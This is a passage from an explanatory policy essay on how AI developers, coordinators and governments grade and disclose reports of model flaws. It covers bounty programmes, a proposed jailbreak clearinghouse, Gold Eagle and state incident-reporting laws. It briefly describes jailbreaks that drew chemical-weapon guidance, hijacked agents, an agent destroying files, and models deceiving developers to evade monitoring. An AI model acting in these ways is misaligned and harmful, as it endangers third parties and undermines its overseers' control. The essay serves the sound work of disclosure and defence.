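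Wrongly merged reports are a smaller problem for Microsoft, because when programmers fix one bug, the other bug keeps producing crash reports and soon stands out. An AI developer can't count on getting more reports, because people report model flaws voluntarily, and someone whose report was closed as "fixed" may not bother to send another. After a fix, the developer should rerun the prompts from every report in the group and reopen any report whose prompts still trigger the flaw.

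The number of reports in a group is also a poor measure of harm. One computer sent Microsoft 27,000 of the malware reports. A developer should count the people affected, using its own logs where it can, so that a campaign by a few annoyed users doesn't push a minor flaw to the front of the queue.

### Acting before the review is finished

A developer doesn't always need to know whether a report is true before reducing the danger. A temporary measure is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes.

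For Report B, suppose a stricter filter would stop 80% of the harm, but would also block harmless coding requests, at a cost of 20 points a week. The expected harm is 60 points a week, so the filter prevents 48 and saves 28 overall. It would be worth using as long as the probability that the report is real is above 25%:

```
Probability × 100 × 0.80 > 20
Probability > 0.25
```

The developer hardly needs the calculation for the recovery folder in Report D or the limit on which orders the agent in Report A can see, because both take so little work. Report C is harder, because a quick change that makes the chatbot more sceptical could also make it dismiss people describing real abuse.

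A report should usually move down the queue after the team takes a temporary measure, but the team has to include the harm from the measure in the new index. With the filter in place, the expected harm from Report B falls to 12 points a week, which would give it an index of 1.2 and put it behind Report C. But the filter itself causes users 20 points of harm a week until somebody finishes the review. Adding that gives an index of 3.2, so the team should still review Report B before Report C. If the team leaves out the filter's harm, a filter meant to last a week may stay for a year, even if the report was false.

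## Who should grade reports: developers, coordinators or governments

Developers usually grade the reports about their own models. A developer has the logs, knows how many people use the model and can fix the flaw. But it also has an incentive to grade flaws too low, because it pays the bounty and may have to restrict a profitable product if it grades a flaw as severe. Coordinators and governments have other strengths and other reasons to get a grade wrong.

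| Grader | What it knows best | What it often lacks | Reasons to grade too low | Reasons to grade too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own logs, model versions and users | Reports about competitors' models | Bounty payments, embarrassment, lost sales | Fear that a regulator will act first |
| Coordinator | Flaws that affect several companies | Developers' logs | Dependence on developers' goodwill, and perhaps their money | A wish to show that its work matters |
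| Government | What criminals and hostile states are doing | Staff, and familiarity with the product | A wish to protect a national industry | Blame for any attack it had dismissed |

For most of the five invented reports, an outside grader would have to rely on the developer's logs, but anyone who can run the jailbreak in Report B can test how much it adds to what weaker models offer. A high grade for a jailbreak can also harm the developer badly, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. Outside grading therefore makes more sense for jailbreaks than for the other reports.

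### What bug bounties accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, analysed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The policies that did mention them treated some common flaws as follows:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
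|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Most of these companies would accept Report A, and most would reject Report B. Report C could be accepted or rejected. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with a wider mismatch that Piao and colleagues found when they compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies focused on technical attacks.

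The companies' most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That holds when the jailbreak produces a rude poem, but not in Report B, where the victim is somebody else. Google also argues that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, which is a good reason not to promise a fix, but a developer still needs to know which jailbreaks are dangerous. Meta excludes findings that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which would probably rule out a failure as rare as the one in Report D.

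The study's data end in August 2025, and some programmes have changed since. The table below combines its findings with details of OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty and the account of current programmes by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want developers to make their reporting and grading more open.

| Company | What it accepts | What it publishes about grading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents and other plausible abuse; jailbreaks only in separate campaigns, such as one on biological weapons | Some entry conditions, such as how often an injection must work; no rubric for weapons jailbreaks |
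| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, unpaid; weapons jailbreaks only from accepted participants | A draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks; no rubric for weapons jailbreaks |
| Google | Security flaws and, through a separate channel, some abuse risks; no jailbreaks | That it assesses impact and probability, and how it calculates them |
| Microsoft | AI security flaws, including inputs that reliably produce highly unexpected output | A severity table for common AI flaws |

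A developer can publish its grading rules and still control the grades, as Microsoft and Google do. But their rules are of little help to someone who has found a dangerous jailbreak if the programme won't accept the report.

### The complaint about unseen rubrics

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to play down jailbreaks because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. A finder who doesn't know the grading criteria cannot easily challenge a low grade. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Even FAR.AI has found that developers listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for fixes.

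Barton-Cooper, reporting as an individual, had a worse experience. In October 2025, he emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

That is good evidence that the reporting mailbox wasn't working, but it doesn't show that developers grade too leniently. That would take a comparison of developers' grades with independent grades of the same jailbreaks, which the essay does not make. Developers' secrecy rules make this comparison difficult. Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings. These agreements may also stop a finder from warning a second company whose model has the same flaw.

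Google has said publicly that it prefers reports made inside its products to a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, because fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. They also tried Google's tools, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither had anywhere to describe the jailbreak method. Without that description, an analyst sees only one bad answer and cannot grade the reusable jailbreak behind it, even if Google is right that a lasting fix is slow.

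Anthropic already allows much of what the essay asks for, but only for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this policy to government pressure over Fable 5, which would explain why the programme for weapons-related reports has stayed closed. Secrecy is also easier to defend for weapons, since a leaked recipe stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for full prompts and harmful outputs, but want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

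### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

The essay proposes two stages. Developers would first narrow their secrecy agreements, accept reports all year and share data on jailbreaks with one another. They would also publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take in reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and the relevant parts of government, and help the finder publish after a limited embargo. Participating developers would pay for the bounties.

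Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes an earlier proposal for a "Disclosure Coordination Center". The center would handle AI flaws in general, including bias and false information, and would publicly track what developers did about them. It could therefore accept Report C, which a clearinghouse for jailbreaks would have to turn away.

A clearinghouse would save more work the more often developers receive the same report. Suppose 12 developers each get 40 jailbreak reports a week, for a total of 480. If finders send each jailbreak to four developers on average, the clearinghouse has to grade only 120 reports, a quarter of the total. If every report is different, it has to grade all 480, and reports could get lost in its single queue. Each developer would still have to test the jailbreaks against its own safeguards.

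The clearinghouse would have interests of its own. If developers fund the bounties, they could threaten to leave when they dislike a grade. The proposal would also bring in outside specialists to check dangerous outputs, and FAR.AI does similar work. These conflicts don't make the proposal wrong, but the clearinghouse should have funding that no single developer can withdraw, and its specialists shouldn't grade models they are being paid to test.

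### Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software

The US government has recently built a clearinghouse for a related problem. In July 2026, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle to handle the growing number of software vulnerabilities that people find with AI. The Treasury leads it, working with CISA and the Department of War, and companies take part voluntarily. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes the process:

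1. Gold Eagle collects AI-generated vulnerability reports and uses AI to remove duplicates and set priorities.
2. It sends selected reports to VINCE, an online platform that the coordinator CERT/CC runs.
3. CERT/CC and CISA triage them using SSVC, the decision-tree system.
4. Vendors and coordinators use the platform to work on each vulnerability and its disclosure.

Gold Eagle's mandate doesn't cover flaws in model behaviour. The executive order that created it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers only to "software vulnerabilities". Report A might qualify as a vulnerability in the shop's software, but Reports B and C would not. Report E, if true, would be an incident. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a legal briefing, explains that active incidents should still go through the existing reporting channels.

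A month after the launch, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for human review. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told the publication that he expected most finders to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. He also thought worries about false reports were a little out of date, because organisations had become better at recognising them.

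Other objections were about who would run the clearinghouse. Moussouris said the Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA have built over decades, and Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor would rather rebuild CISA. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would be an obvious target for hackers. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would be a target too, and a thief could use a stolen prompt immediately.

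Some of these experts have a commercial interest, since Chainguard runs its own coordination project. Stamos rejected the idea of a new government clearinghouse, but Lorenc and Moussouris saw some use for one. Lorenc thought government had an important job in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it, and Moussouris saw real value in checking and deduplicating reports before they reach the software's maintainers.

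Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a central body can't set a single order for fixing vulnerabilities that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. The same is true of AI developers. An outside body could grade how severe a jailbreak is, but the developer would still have to decide its place in the queue, because that depends on the other reports, the analysts available and how quickly engineers can fix the flaw.

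The shortage of analysts could delay the handling of AI model flaws, because FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, can send reports to CERT/CC, where they may wait for the same people as Gold Eagle's software vulnerabilities.

### Which incidents the law requires developers to report

Gold Eagle is voluntary, but two US states have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer whose models all used less has no duty to report, however capable those models are. California encourages but doesn't require covered developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

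Both laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

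A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
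| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Who reviews the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
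| First annual summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Davis Polk (2026) gives New York's starting date. In both states, the agency must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public.

As described, none of the five invented reports would meet this threshold. Report A exposes one order, and Report D destroys files without injuring anyone. In Report C, the harm is spread over thousands of conversations instead of a single incident, and nobody has lost control of the chatbot. Report E concerns customer data, and even the theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody gets hurt.

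The jailbreak in Report B is not an incident until somebody uses it, and even then it might not count. The laws cover expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they cover cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a person who followed the jailbroken model's advice step by step would probably fall outside that definition, however much damage it did.

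The laws also use a different baseline from Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), Anthropic's draft scale, to measure what a model adds. They exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that chatbots use. Under CJS, a jailbreak can score zero because other AI models already give the same help. A developer therefore can't use a CJS score of zero to decide that it has nothing to report.

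### Whether deadlines sort reports well

A short deadline can lead a developer to file before it knows what happened. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a filing costs $20,000 in staff time and the developer expects the full $1 million fine for failing to report a qualifying event. Filing then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that an event qualifies is above 2%. About 49 in 50 events just above that threshold would not qualify.

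Several things make such a flood less likely. The threshold is high, so few events should come close to it. The most doubtful cases will probably involve deception, where the developer has to judge what a model was doing and how much the risk has grown. Developers may also be reluctant to create records that could help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this fear already leads companies to ignore jailbreak reports. Both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which reduces the worry but doesn't remove it.

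A backlog can also delay the deadline. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If a report sits unopened for ten weeks, the developer could argue that it discovered nothing until then, which would in effect give an overloaded team about 12 weeks. New York's wording is somewhat stricter because the period can start before the developer has reached a firm conclusion, but a developer could still argue that it hadn't learned the facts in an unopened email. Either state could prevent this by counting from the day the report arrived, though this would lead to more hasty filings.

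The agencies will need a way to sort the reports they receive. Both laws require the reporting form to include fields for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither requires a field for how confident the developer is. Adding one could let analysts read confirmed incidents before precautionary ones. Both laws let developers amend a report later, so an early filing needn't be complete.

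New York has also dealt with part of the staffing problem by charging large developers for the new office's running costs. This funding should be more secure than that of the National Vulnerability Database, which lost about half its money when one agency stopped contributing. It is less clear what will happen after a report arrives. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the consequences of California's incident reports uncertain.

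Fixed deadlines therefore help ensure that a government hears about a disaster, but they do almost nothing to sort the thousands of reports below the threshold, which developers will still have to grade themselves.

### How each side would divide the work

CNAS would have the US government grade reports of jailbreaks. Its plan relies on the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models.

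| Task | Usual practice now | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in reports | Each developer | Clearinghouse | CAISI and NSA |
| Reproduce and grade | Each developer | Clearinghouse, with outside specialists | CAISI and NSA, which would also test other companies' models |
| Fix the flaw | Each developer | Each developer, during an embargo | Each developer, with government action in proportion to the risk |
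| Decide on publication | Developer's consent, in the closed bounties | Finder, after the embargo | CAISI and NSA |

Government testers can be skilled. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it, though grading hundreds of reports from strangers is a different task. A government that grades reports would also be judging the evidence for its own decisions, since a high grade could justify cutting off public access to a model. CNAS wants the response to follow from the assessment, and it will be easier to believe that it does if a separate body can check the grade.

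A workable compromise would have developers grade every report first and send an outside body only the most serious jailbreaks and any whose grade the finder disputes. The outside body would then need far fewer analysts. But a developer could avoid outside review of a jailbreak by grading it low, so this arrangement depends on finders being able to appeal.

### Appeals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert should hear appeals against a developer's grade. If the developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. This would discourage developers from habitually undergrading reports while leaving them in charge of their own products.

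Appeals take time that an overloaded team doesn't have. Suppose a team reviews 100 reports a week, finders appeal 10 of the grades, and each appeal takes as much work as two reviews. If the same team handles the appeals, they use a fifth of its capacity. A developer could limit appeals to cases where a different grade would change the action. It could also require the finder to name the part of the rubric that the analyst got wrong, which is possible only if the finder can read the rubric.

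Appeals by finders mostly correct grades that are too low, because finders rarely complain that a grade is too high. An independent expert should therefore also regrade a random sample. Suppose the expert regrades 50 reports and finds that the developer graded 15 too low and 3 too high. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen less than 1 time in 100. Fifty regraded reports would therefore be enough to reveal a strong bias, which a few appeals could not do.

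### Published backlog figures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks each model has, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. Developers could publish the same figures for their own queues. Finders would then know how long they might wait, and a government could see which companies were falling behind. Moussouris advises organisations to record their repair rates before starting a new programme so they can tell whether it helped.

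The main argument against publishing backlog sizes is that a simple count rewards developers for accepting fewer reports. Suppose one developer accepts reports from anyone, receives 1,000 in a quarter and still has 300 waiting at the end. Another accepts reports only from invited researchers, receives 50 and has 5 waiting. The first looks 60 times worse, although it reviewed 700 reports and the second reviewed 45. A developer can also shrink its backlog by relabelling reports, as happened when NIST moved tens of thousands of unenriched CVEs into "Not Scheduled".

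Detailed figures could also help attackers by showing which kinds of flaw a developer is slow to fix. Quarterly totals would avoid most of that risk. They should include the number of reports received, reviewed and closed without review, and the typical age of those still waiting. A developer that closed 300 old reports without review would then have to publish that number.
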